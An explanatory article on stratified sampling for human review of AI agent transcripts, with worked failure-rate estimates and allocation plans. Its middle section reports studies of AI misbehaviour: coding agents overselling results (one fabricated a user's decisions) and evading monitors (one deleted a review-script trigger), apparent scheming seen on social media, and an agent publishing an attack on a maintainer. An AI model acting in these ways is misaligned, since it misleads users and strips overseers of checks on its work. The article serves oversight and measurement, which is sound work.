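# Stratified sampling for human review of AI agent outputs

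## What people review and what they want to learn from it

Stratified sampling is a method for choosing which of an AI agent's outputs people should read. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools, using each result to choose its next action, until the task ends. Companies run agents far more often than anyone can check, so they judge an agent's quality from the few outputs that somebody read. In stratified sampling, a team sorts all the outputs into groups of known size, reads a chosen number from each group, and weights each output it reads by the number of outputs it represents.

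Statisticians developed stratified sampling for surveys of people, farms and businesses. The arithmetic is much the same for AI agents, but their outputs are less familiar objects of review.

### One run, start to finish

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the request to the final result. The *transcript* is the full record of the run, including the messages, the *tool calls* and whatever the tools returned. A tool call is a step in which the agent acts through software, for example by looking up an order or sending a payment. Many engineers call the transcript a "trace" or "trajectory", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build tests, calls a run a "trial".

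*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes a printed run by an agent that used GPT-4o. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o, but the agent's mistake is an ordinary one. A customer called Yusuf Rossi, played by another language model, has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so both items have to go into the same request.

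The agent asks for an email address. Rossi would rather not give it and offers a name and zip code instead. The agent makes three tool calls to find the account, fetch the order and list the keyboards. It offers two keyboards, Rossi picks one and confirms, and a fourth call makes the exchange and refunds $3.17 to the credit card. The tool returns an order record whose status has changed from "delivered" to "exchange requested". Rossi then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable model, gets a confirmation and calls the exchange tool again, which returns an error because the shop's software exchanges only delivered orders. The seventh and last call passes Rossi to a human colleague, with a note that the order's status is "delivered", which stopped being true after the first exchange.

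A *reviewer*, a person who reads the transcript and judges it, has to decide whether this run passed or failed. It failed because Rossi's opening message had mentioned "a couple of exchanges", and the agent used up the one allowed exchange on the keyboard. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a set of answers for engineers, recommends such a yes-or-no verdict over a score from 1 to 5. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and when unsure they tend to choose a middle score.

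The agent's closing message is poor evidence for judging a run. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", when what matters is whether the database holds a reservation. Checking the database is not enough either. Yao and colleagues scored runs automatically, mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. They point out that a run can pass this check even though the agent broke a rule, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. A careful reviewer therefore needs both the transcript and the final state, which take time to check.

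### Why most runs go unread

Review time depends on the runs and on the question. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run of an industrial multi-agent system. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 minutes for a τ-bench customer-service run and 30 for a data-science one. Its annotators only checked errors that a *grader* (a language model that judges outputs automatically) had already flagged, which is easier than a full review. *MAADBench* (2026) cites 27.5 minutes per annotator for one earlier dataset and about 115 person-minutes for another, in which one person read for 35 minutes and four rounds of checking took 20 minutes each.

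Some transcripts are so long that people can hardly read them without help. The failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 50,000 words. Its annotators started from passages that a language model had marked as suspect.

Suppose a retailer's agent, doing work like the Rossi exchange, completes 10,000 runs a week, and the team has time to review 400. At 20 minutes each, 400 reviews take 133 hours, which is more than three people work in a week. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 83 people.

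| Group of runs | Runs per week | Share that fail | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence (for example, large refunds) | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Other runs with a warning sign | 2,500 | 6% | 150 |
| All remaining runs | 7,000 | 1% | 70 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.2% | 320 |

Here, a run has a warning sign if it was long or heavy on tool calls, if the agent's confidence was low, or if automatic graders disagreed about it. A high-consequence run with a warning sign counts only as high-consequence, so no run appears twice. The team can get the second column from its logs, but it can learn about the two columns on the right only through reviews.

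### The statistical terms, on one week of runs

The *population* is the set of runs the team wants to know about, here all 10,000 from the week. Its *failure rate* is the share of runs that reviewers would judge to have failed if they read them all, here 3.2%. The *sampling frame* is the list the team draws from, such as a log table with one row per run. The frame often differs from the population, though people tend to treat them as the same.

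The *unit of review* is whatever gets one verdict. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) divides an agent's history into messages, steps (one request to the model and what follows from it), turns (everything between a user's input and the reply) and sessions (all the turns of a task). A team could also judge final answers alone. The choice of unit changes the failure rate. The Rossi run has 14 steps (seven tool calls and seven messages to the customer), and a strict reviewer might fault three of them: the premature exchange, the second attempt, and the false note to the colleague. The failure rate would then be three in 14 if the unit is a step, and one in one if it is the whole run.

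A run can also pass review even though some of its steps were bad. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows a question-answering run that would pass a run-level review because its final answer was correct, although the agents wasted eight search cycles and one agent confirmed a fact that its own reasoning contradicted. A rate per step and a rate per run measure different things and should not be compared. In the retailer's week, the unit of review is the run.

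In a *simple random sample* of 400, every possible set of 400 runs has the same chance of selection. A run's *inclusion probability* is the chance, fixed before the draw, that it is selected. Here it is 400/10,000, or 4%, for every run, so each reviewed run represents 25 runs. This number is the run's *weight*, which matters more when groups are sampled at different rates.

Say the reviewers find 14 failures in their 400. Their *estimate* of the failure rate is 14/400, or 3.5%. Another draw would have given another number, perhaps 11 failures or 16. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value that comes from the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of n runs and a true failure rate p, it is approximately

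√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.032 × 0.968/400) ≈ 0.0088,

or 0.88 percentage points. (It falls to 0.86 when one allows for the fact that 400 is 4% of a finite population.) The formula has n under a square root, so halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews.

The team does not know p, so it puts its own estimate of 3.5% into the formula, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The usual 95% *confidence interval* is the range within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, here 1.7% to 5.3%. If the team repeated the whole draw many times and built an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. With only 14 failures, this symmetric formula is a bit crude, and a common alternative, the Wilson interval, runs from 2.1% to 5.8%. Both intervals are too wide for the team to tell whether last Tuesday's update pushed failures from 3% to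 4%.

*Bias* is the gap between the true rate and the average of the estimates from all the samples the team could have drawn. A simple random sample from a complete list gives an unbiased estimate, because the estimates that are too high and too low average out to the true rate. If reviewers skip every long transcript, and long transcripts have a higher rate than the rest, the estimate will tend to be too low every week. Reviewing more transcripts in the same way shrinks the standard error but not the bias, so the wrong estimate looks more precise.

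### Runs that never reach the list

A tired reviewer can bias the review, but the team can talk to that reviewer. The log can introduce the same bias before anyone draws a sample, and that bias leaves few signs.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, says logging tools should not capture instructions, messages or model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also opt-in. A team that never changed the defaults may therefore have a list of runs with model names and token counts but no content to review. Even if a team opts in, the standard allows the software to truncate messages and warns that the content may exceed what the storage system accepts.

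Size limits exclude the longest runs, which are not a random sample of all runs. Suppose the retailer's log loses 1,000 of the 2,500 runs with a warning sign because their transcripts are too big. Those runs have an inclusion probability of zero. If they fail at the group's 6% rate, the log also loses 60 failures, leaving a sampling frame of 9,000 runs with 260 failures, a rate of 2.9%. Even if the team reviewed all 9,000 without a mistake, it would report 2.9%. If the longest runs fail more often than the rest of their group, the error is larger.

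Shortened transcripts cause similar damage even when the row count is correct. Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, had language models label retail transcripts from the τ-bench family in which a program had clipped tool arguments and results to 110 characters. They caution that a label can point to a real event in such a transcript even when the visible text isn't enough to support it. In the Rossi run, a 110-character limit would cut off the order record in the middle of the customer's address, well before the field with the new status. The error message from the second exchange is short enough to survive whole, so a reviewer would see the refusal but not the change of status that caused it. If reviewers set such runs aside as impossible to judge, those runs are missing from the sample, as they would be if the log had lost them. If reviewers pass them for lack of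 evidence, the measured failure rate drops even though the agent did no better.

A logged session may also be incomplete. Zheng and Yang found that requests in the same piece of work can arrive hours or days apart, so a logging system that closes a session after a short silence may record one session as two. Each half then has its own chance of selection, and a reviewer who gets the second half can't see what the customer originally asked for. They also found that in 80% of the sessions on their own service, software had summarised, cut or edited earlier parts of the model's context. The log may still hold the original text, but a team that rebuilds its transcripts from the last request to the model will get only the altered version.

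An easy precaution is to count the week's runs from another source, such as billing records, and compare that count with the number of complete transcripts in the sampling frame.

### Three reasons to read

A team might use its 400 reviews to estimate the failure rate, to find kinds of failure nobody had thought of, or to check whether an automatic grader can be trusted. Most teams want to do all three, but each goal calls for a different sample.

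To estimate a failure rate, a team has to review a representative sample of runs, or at least know each run's probability of being selected so that it can correct for the runs it favoured. The sample doesn't have to contain many failures, since a low number may simply mean that the agent is good.

When the purpose is to discover failures, reviewers want as many different kinds as possible and do not much care how common each one is. hamel.dev advises starting with about 100 diverse transcripts and continuing until new ones reveal no new kinds of failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also describes a first review of roughly 100, but warns that it cannot give a stable rate for rare failures and that estimating one requires a separate sampling design. Even if the 100 were a simple random sample, three failures among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about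 0.6% to 8.5%.

*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) tested this conflict on benchmark tasks for agents. One strategy chose which tasks to run using a language model's judgements of their difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it exposed a median of 53 failures, against 27.4 for random selection with the same number of tasks. On web-browsing tasks, it exposed 44 against 30.3. But it was not effective for estimating the success rate on the whole benchmark. In the retailer's week, a team that used all 400 reviews on the high-consequence runs would find about 80 failures, compared with about 13 in a simple random sample. It would also see a failure rate of 20% and learn nothing about the 220 failures in the other two groups.

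Checking a grader requires many passing and many failing outputs, because a grader can misjudge either. hamel.dev suggests 100 to 200 human-labelled examples for each kind of failure, with 30 to 50 failures, when possible, in the portion held back for the final test. At a failure rate of 3.2%, a simple random sample needs about 940 reviews to produce 30 failures of all kinds together. Teams therefore search for failures to fill the test set. The resulting set may be half failures, so it doesn't show how often the agent fails.

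Even when reviewers are checking a grader, the right sample depends on the exact question. Pisupati and colleagues' annotators read only runs in which a grader had flagged at least one error. This is an efficient way to learn how often a flag is correct, but it cannot show how many errors the graders missed, because the annotators never read runs that no grader had flagged.

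## Two skewed samples: well-known failures and easy random cases

Most teams read whatever outputs are easiest to get rather than choosing a sample to suit their question. These tend to be either failures that somebody has already pointed out or a small random draw from the log. Both give a lopsided picture of the agent, but only the known failures are a biased sample. A small random draw is lopsided because it contains very few of the cases the team is worried about.

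A collection of known failures consists of runs that reached the reviewers because someone noticed a problem and reported or publicised it, whether in a complaint, a support ticket, a screenshot on social media or a news story. Unlike in a random draw, the team doesn't know how likely each failed run was to be included, because nobody set that chance beforehand or can work it out afterwards.

### Why complaints don't add up to a failure rate

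The retailer's agent fails 320 times a week. Suppose customers complain about 40% of the failures in high-consequence runs and 10% of the rest, which makes 40 + 15 + 7 = 62 complaints. Dividing by 10,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of 0.62%, about a fifth of the true rate. Complaints also overrepresent high-consequence runs, which account for 65% of the complaints but only 31% of the failures.

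Weighting can't correct this, because the team doesn't know the inclusion probabilities needed to calculate the weights. Sixty-two complaints would mean 124 failures if customers reported one in two, but 1,240 if they reported one in 20, and the team can't tell from the complaints which rate is right. Some failures also have an inclusion probability at or near zero, since few customers write in to say that their refund was too large, and weighting can't recover a kind of failure that never enters the collection.

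Comparisons between weeks are also risky, because complaints can double after the retailer adds a "report a problem" button even if the agent is as good as before.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same defect, with more steps between the failure and the record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it; then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions. If each filter lets through 80% of the incidents that reach it, 26% get through all six; if each lets through half, fewer than 2% do. The paper's example of an incident with a high inclusion probability is a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States. Its example of a low one is a credit-scoring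 model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English, and that its owner eventually replaces without anyone having named the pattern.

### How publicity and user reports distort the picture

Researchers who work with incident databases acknowledge this skew fairly openly. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that such data typically reflects reporting behaviour more than what occurred. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, cautions that large, English-speaking AI companies are overrepresented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, points to a bias towards sudden and alarming events. A child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event.

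Failures appear on social media sooner than in the news, but the sample is no more representative. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for posts with screenshots or shared chats in which an AI system appeared to pursue, perhaps covertly, something its users had not wanted. They started with 3.4 million posts, narrowed the set with language models, and ended up with 698 separate incidents over five months. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, nearly fivefold, while the number of posts that passed their first screen rose only 1.7-fold.

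The rise may reflect a change in how agents behave, but the authors say wider use of agents or a change in reporting habits could also explain it. They have no count of all the interactions in which such behaviour could have occurred. The posts in their data came from people with X accounts who recognised what they saw, found it dramatic enough to share and weren't bound by an employer's confidentiality rules. The authors think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggests, but they can't tell by how much.

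Reports and rates can move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots gave a bad reply, meaning one that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm or failed to discourage them, when people in the US sought support about either. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news articles, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on user numbers, they estimated that the number of such conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while the number with a bad reply grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad reply therefore fell from about 60% to 33%. Counting news stories could not have produced even this rough estimate. It is rough because it extends ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and their own simulation gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion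 that use had risen while harm per use had fallen.

A company's own user feedback is more direct evidence, but it covers only what users notice and report. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and counted a failure only where the developer objected in the chat, so it missed cases where the developer discarded the code or fixed it by hand without complaining. Even so, the failures it found were very different from the ones that make the news. The most common kind, in 38% of the 16,118 episodes, was an agent breaking an explicit instruction. About 90% of episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. Someone who had learned about coding agents from stories of deleted databases would therefore look for the wrong thing most of the time.

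User feedback is least useful for finding failures that users like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A team that reviewed only thumbs-down conversations would therefore tend to miss them. These were chats, not agent runs, but a customer who receives too large a refund from an agent may also be pleased with the mistake. At the image-sharing site Pinterest, user reports also correlated only weakly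 with the measured prevalence of harmful content.

### What a small random sample misses

A random sample from a complete log has none of these problems. A failure's chance of being selected doesn't depend on how dramatic it was, or on whether the customer noticed or anyone complained. The resulting estimate is unbiased even when the sample is tiny.

Random sampling makes most of the reading dull. About 387 of the retailer's 400 random reviews would be of runs that passed, so reviewers would spend 129 of their 133 hours confirming that the agent had done its job. Only about 20 of the 400 runs would be high-consequence, and about four of those would be failures.

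Rarer failures may not show up at all. If a share p of runs fail, the chance that n random reviews contain no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent fails once in every 200 runs, a team that reads 100 random runs has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61) of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the team needs to read 598 runs, the smallest n for which 0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Even then, the sample may contain only one failure, which is too few to learn much about causes.

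The estimate is unbiased because its average over all possible samples is exactly the true rate, 0.5%. In this example, 61% of samples give an estimate of 0%, 30% give 1%, and most of the rest give 2%. No sample of 100 can give 0.5%, because the number of failures in it must be a whole number.

The problem is worse for the most serious failures, because they are often among the rarest. If ten of the retailer's 10,000 weekly runs sent money to the wrong person, a random sample of 400 would miss all ten about 67% of the time.

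What may a team conclude when it finds nothing? Statisticians have a shortcut called the *rule of three*: if n random reviews turn up no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The rule comes from the formula above. Instead of fixing p, the team looks for the highest p at which an empty sample would still happen at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. For 100 clean reviews, the limit is about 3% (2.95% without the approximation). At the retailer, a 3% rate would mean 300 failures a week, so 100 clean reviews can't rule out a failure rate almost as high as the actual one. With 400 clean reviews, the limit drops to 0.75%, or 75 failures a week.

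The rule holds only if the runs are drawn at random and the reviewers recognise a failure when they read one. It doesn't apply to 100 clean runs that the agent's developers picked for a demonstration. If reviewers catch only four in five failures, the limit after 100 clean reviews rises from about 3% to 3.7%.

### From anecdotes to a rate: coding agents

Most public evidence about misbehaving coding agents has been anecdotal. In one careful account, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt described how agents overstated their results in his own work. He acknowledged that the way he uses them, often on very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, probably makes such problems both more common and more visible. His examples are therefore a sample with unknown inclusion probabilities.

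In August 2026, a research group inspired by Greenblatt's account tried to find out how often such things happen in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions. Some came from the group's own work and the rest from SWE-chat, a public dataset of sessions that developers had agreed to share. The researchers looked for two behaviours:

- *Overselling* means giving the user a rosier account of the work than the evidence supports. In one session, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions for the user. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them to a file as if they were real.
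- *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. In one session, a script stopped the agent from making changes it was supposed to delegate, so it deleted the trigger for the script.

The group could not read all 8,600 coding sessions, so it used a language model to grade them. Claude Fable first drafted a detailed rubric for each behaviour from a rough description and some annotated examples, and the researchers rewrote it by hand where necessary. Another model, Opus 5, then applied the rubric to each session and recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe, meaning flagrant or serious in its consequences.

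The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases that the grader had marked as severe, compared its verdicts with their own labels on a small set, and revised the wording. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case that a severe behaviour was absent and then decide whether the original verdict should stand. People reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubrics again.

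| Sessions | Behaviour | Number graded | Present at all | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

This is a large improvement on anecdotes because it also counts the sessions without a problem. But the two datasets gave very different results, so 1.9% is the rate in one collection of volunteers' sessions, not the rate for coding agents in general. One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no review process for an agent to evade. Treating all 4,990 sessions as independent draws would give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, but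 the real uncertainty is greater because so many cases came from one person.

Transluce also broke the results down by model but warned readers not to compare the models. The grader found overselling in 62% of the 37 sessions with Haiku 4.5 and 17% of the 46 sessions with Opus 4.7. The samples were small, and developers had chosen which model to use for which job. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same tasks.

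The group particularly wanted to avoid false alarms among the severe cases, so the spot checks by people and the sceptical model both concentrated on sessions that the grader had flagged. Only the small hand-labelled set could reveal cases that the grader had missed, and the post gives no figure for them. The grader probably did miss some, because the researchers found that omissions, such as never starting a required review, were harder to catch than active misbehaviour, and they told the grader to treat anything uncertain as not severe.

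Even a low miss rate would matter, because about 4,895 of the SWE-chat sessions had no severe flag for monitor evasion. If 1% of those were severe, that would add 49 cases and raise the rate from 1.9% to 2.9%. Checking 100 random unflagged sessions and finding no missed case wouldn't rule this out. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 147 cases, which is more than the grader found.

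### Five ways to pick runs for review

On hamel.dev, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to test AI products, compare five common ways of choosing which transcripts to read. The last column here shows how they apply to the retailer.

| Method | How it works | Main limitation | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every run has the same chance | A small batch can miss rare cases | 400 reviews yield about 13 failures |
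| Clustering | Software groups runs with similar content, and the team takes examples from each group | The groups depend on the features and settings chosen | Grouping by product would scatter the failed double exchanges |
| Extreme values | The team reads the slowest runs, or those with the most tool calls | An extreme value may have nothing to do with quality | Some long runs just have talkative customers |
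| Classification | A grader or other model flags likely failures | It favours problems it already knows how to find | A model built to spot refund errors may pass over a bad exchange |
| Feedback | The team reads runs that users disliked | It misses whatever users don't report | Oversized refunds never come up |

Husain and Shankar order the methods from most exploratory to most targeted. They advise new teams to explore first and to rely more on specific signals as they learn what goes wrong. To study a rare failure, they recommend searching for signs that tend to accompany it, such as repeated attempts or a certain sequence of tool calls. This is a good way to collect examples, but like any review of only flagged runs, it can't measure the failure rate or find failures that carry no flag.

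Their remedy is to keep some random runs in every batch, however good the signals become, so that reviewers have a chance to find failures that none of the signals capture.

### What each habit is good for

Known failures make good tests. Husain and Shankar suggest adding confirmed failures to a set of examples that the team reruns whenever it changes the application, much as programmers keep a test for every bug they have fixed. The retailer could keep the Rossi request, with its two exchanges on one order, and try it on each new version of the agent. The team is only checking whether a failure it thought it had fixed has come back, so it doesn't matter how it found the case or how common the case is. Such sets often grow to 100 examples or more. An example that every version passes is no longer useful, so the team can run it less often or drop it.

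A single well-documented failure can also show that a behavior is possible outside a laboratory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and published a blog post attacking the maintainer after he rejected it. A team that wants to know how often its own agent does something similar can group outputs with the warning signs into a stratum and sample from it.

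Random draws can find failures that nobody has thought of. Every other method depends on what a customer, a journalist, or the engineer who wrote the grader's instructions thinks a failure looks like. Even a small random draw is likely to catch a rare failure if it is repeated every week. Suppose the retailer sets aside 40 of its 400 weekly reviews for random runs, and a new kind of failure affects 1% of all runs without triggering a complaint or a flag. The chance of drawing at least one affected run is 33% in any one week and 98% over ten weeks.

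## How stratified sampling works

Stratified sampling lets a team read a larger share of the suspicious runs than of the others and still get an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. To do this, the team has to know how many runs of each kind there were and how likely it was to pick each run.

### Four steps

The team first divides the sampling frame into groups, or *strata*, so that every run belongs to exactly one *stratum*. It must assign runs using facts known before anyone reads a transcript, such as refund size or the number of tool calls. "Runs in which the agent was rude" won't work as a stratum, because somebody would have to read all 10,000 runs to find out which belong. The retailer's three groups (high-consequence, warning sign and remaining) can serve as strata.

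Next, the team counts the runs in each stratum. The counts come from the whole log, so they have no sampling error.

The team then decides how many runs to review in each stratum, and a computer draws them at random. Suppose the team chooses 100, 125 and 175. Each high-consequence run then has an inclusion probability of 100/500, or one in five, and therefore a weight of 5. Reviewers mustn't swap a long transcript for a shorter one, because nobody could then work out the true inclusion probabilities.

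After the reviews, the team multiplies each failure by its weight:

| Stratum | Runs | Reviewed | Weight | Failures found | Failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 500 | 100 | 5 | 21 | 105 |
| Warning sign | 2,500 | 125 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Remaining | 7,000 | 175 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 30 | 325 |

The estimate is 325 failures in 10,000 runs, or 3.25%, and the true rate is 3.2%. A team that forgot the weights would report 30/400, or 7.5%.

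### The estimate and its weights

Statisticians usually write the same calculation with rates instead of counts. If W_h is stratum h's share of all runs and p̂_h is the failure rate that reviewers found there, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h = 0.05 × 21% + 0.25 × 5.6% + 0.70 × 1.14% = 3.25%.

This works because the true failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in the strata. A simple random sample from each stratum gives an unbiased estimate of that stratum's rate, and a weighted sum of unbiased estimates is also unbiased. Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory, pointed out that the estimate requires no assumption about the population, provided the sample includes something from every stratum (Neyman, 1934). Poorly chosen strata make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

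People who use someone else's stratified sample can easily forget the weights. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. To study errors on general tasks, the researchers sampled 20 runs with full marks and 60 without for each of 70 combinations of model and harness. Every combination therefore has a 25% success rate in the sample, regardless of how it did on the benchmark. The researchers kept the inclusion probabilities and warn that their raw error counts don't show how common each error is.

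### How precise the estimate is

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h,

where p_h is the true failure rate in the stratum and n_h is the number of reviews there. The part p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h is the ordinary variance of a failure rate from a simple random sample. The estimate multiplies each stratum's rate by W_h, and multiplying a quantity by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h². The variances then add up because the team draws each stratum's sample independently. In practice the team puts the rates it found into the formula, as it would for a simple random sample.

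The simplest plan is *proportional allocation*, which gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the runs. For the retailer, that means 20, 100 and 280 reviews. The standard error comes to 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.88 for a simple random sample. (Both figures ignore the finite-population correction, as do the other standard errors for the retailer below. It would lower them by only 0.01 or 0.02 points.)

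That is a disappointingly small improvement for the extra work, because proportional allocation removes only one of the two sources of chance variation in a simple random sample. It fixes how many runs come from each stratum, so the sample can't contain too many or too few high-consequence runs. But the runs drawn within each stratum may still include more or fewer failures than usual. The retailer's total variance per run is 0.032 × 0.968 = 0.0310. Differences between the strata's failure rates account for only 0.0019 of this, or 6%, and proportional allocation doesn't remove the other 94%.

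### How many reviews each stratum should get

The team can do better by moving reviews to where they reduce the variance most. According to *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on choosing samples as results come in, one more review in a stratum reduces its part of the variance in proportion to

W_h² S_h² / [n_h(n_h + 1)],

where S_h is the standard deviation within the stratum. For yes-or-no verdicts, S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)). Under proportional allocation, an extra high-consequence review would reduce the retailer's variance about 15 times as much as an extra review of a remaining run. The team should therefore keep moving reviews from the remaining runs to the high-consequence ones, and the advantage shrinks as it does so. It should stop when an extra review would help equally in every stratum, which happens when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. This is *Neyman allocation*:

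n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_j S_j.

For the retailer, the three products are 0.020, 0.059 and 0.070, so the 400 reviews divide into about 54, 159 and 187. The standard error drops to 0.75 points. A simple random sample would need about 558 reviews to match that, so stratifying saves about 158 reviews, or 53 hours of reading at 20 minutes each.

| Plan | Reviews per stratum | Average failures found | Unweighted rate | Standard error, weighted |
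|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Left to chance | 13 | 3.2% | 0.88 points |
| Proportional | 20, 100, 280 | 13 | 3.2% | 0.85 points |
| Equal | About 133 each | 36 | 9.0% | 0.81 points |
| Neyman | 54, 159, 187 | 22 | 5.5% | 0.75 points |
| Mostly high-consequence | 300, 50, 50 | 64 | 15.9% | 1.30 points |

Neyman allocation still gives the largest share of the reviews to the largest stratum, even though only 1% of its 7,000 runs fail. That stratum's failure rate has a weight of 0.70 in the overall estimate, so a small error in it matters a lot. S_h is highest when half the runs in a stratum fail, so the formula does not simply favour strata with many failures. If every run in a stratum failed, a few reviews would be enough to establish that.

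*Equal allocation* assigns the same number of reviews to each stratum. It is a reasonable choice when the team also wants to compare the strata, and at the retailer it does better than proportional allocation. But the unweighted average of the results is 9%, nearly three times the true rate, so the weights are essential.

The last plan in the table oversamples failure-prone runs too heavily. It finds five times as many failures as a simple random sample, which is useful if the team is collecting examples. But its estimate of the overall failure rate is only as precise as one from 183 random reviews, because 50 reviews represent 7,000 runs. A team may still want to review extra high-consequence runs because failures there do more harm, but this makes the overall estimate somewhat less precise.

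The exact sample sizes don't matter much near the optimum. Round figures of 100, 125 and 175 give a standard error of 0.77 points, almost as low as with Neyman allocation.

If some reviews take longer than others, n_h should be proportional to W_h S_h / √c_h, where c_h is the time one review takes. A longer review has to reduce the error more to justify its time, but the square root limits the adjustment because each further review in a stratum helps less than the one before. Suppose that runs with a warning sign take 45 minutes each to review and all others take 20. In the same 133 hours, the team would review 45, 89 and 156 runs, with a standard error of 0.89 points. If it ignored the difference in review times and kept Neyman's proportions, it could review 36, 106 and 125 runs, with a standard error of 0.91 points, so the adjustment is barely worth making here.

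### Pinterest: more labels or better strata?

Strata can help far more than they do in the retailer's case. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pinterest tests changes to its search engine. Pinterest samples search queries, takes the top 25 results from the old and new versions, and scores their relevance. When people labelled the results, an experiment could typically detect only changes of at least 1.3% to 1.5%.

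Pinterest then switched the labelling to a language model trained on human ratings. The model could label 150,000 results in half an hour, so the company could sample more queries. At the same time, Pinterest replaced simple random sampling with strata based on each query's topic and popularity, and used Neyman's method to divide the queries among them. The smallest detectable change fell to 0.25% or less.

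The researchers separated the effects by comparing the spread of their estimates under different designs:

| Queries | How Pinterest drew them | Formula for the estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Simple random | Simple | 0.184 |
| 2,000 | Stratified | Stratified | 0.096 |
| 5,000 | Stratified | Simple | 0.094 |
| 5,000 | Stratified | Stratified | 0.061 |

Stratification cut the spread by 48% with the number of queries held at 2,000. (The paper reports 52%, which is the share that remained.) Going from 2,000 to 5,000 queries cut it by another 36%, about what the square-root rule predicts for 2.5 times as many labels. Stratification therefore reduced the spread by a factor of 1.9 and the extra labels by a factor of 1.6. The two contributions look closer than Wang and colleagues suggest when they credit stratification with the vast majority of the gain.

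Results from a stratified sample also need to be calculated with a stratified formula. The simple formula gave almost the same spread with 5,000 queries as the stratified formula did with 2,000.

Pinterest gained so much because relevance varied mostly between queries, largely due to their topic and popularity. Rare yes-or-no failures are harder to separate this way. Even in the retailer's high-consequence stratum, four in five runs pass.

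Pinterest stratified the queries with a classifier it already used because it was easier to connect to its systems, although another way of grouping them by topic reduced the variance more. Stratification cannot correct errors in the labels. The model's rating matched the human rating exactly in 73.7% of cases and was within one point on a five-point scale in 91.7%.

### Choosing an allocation without knowing the failure rates

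Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates that the team is trying to estimate. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment could make the estimate less precise than it would be under proportional allocation, and he recommended proportional allocation for surveys whose questions nobody could foresee.

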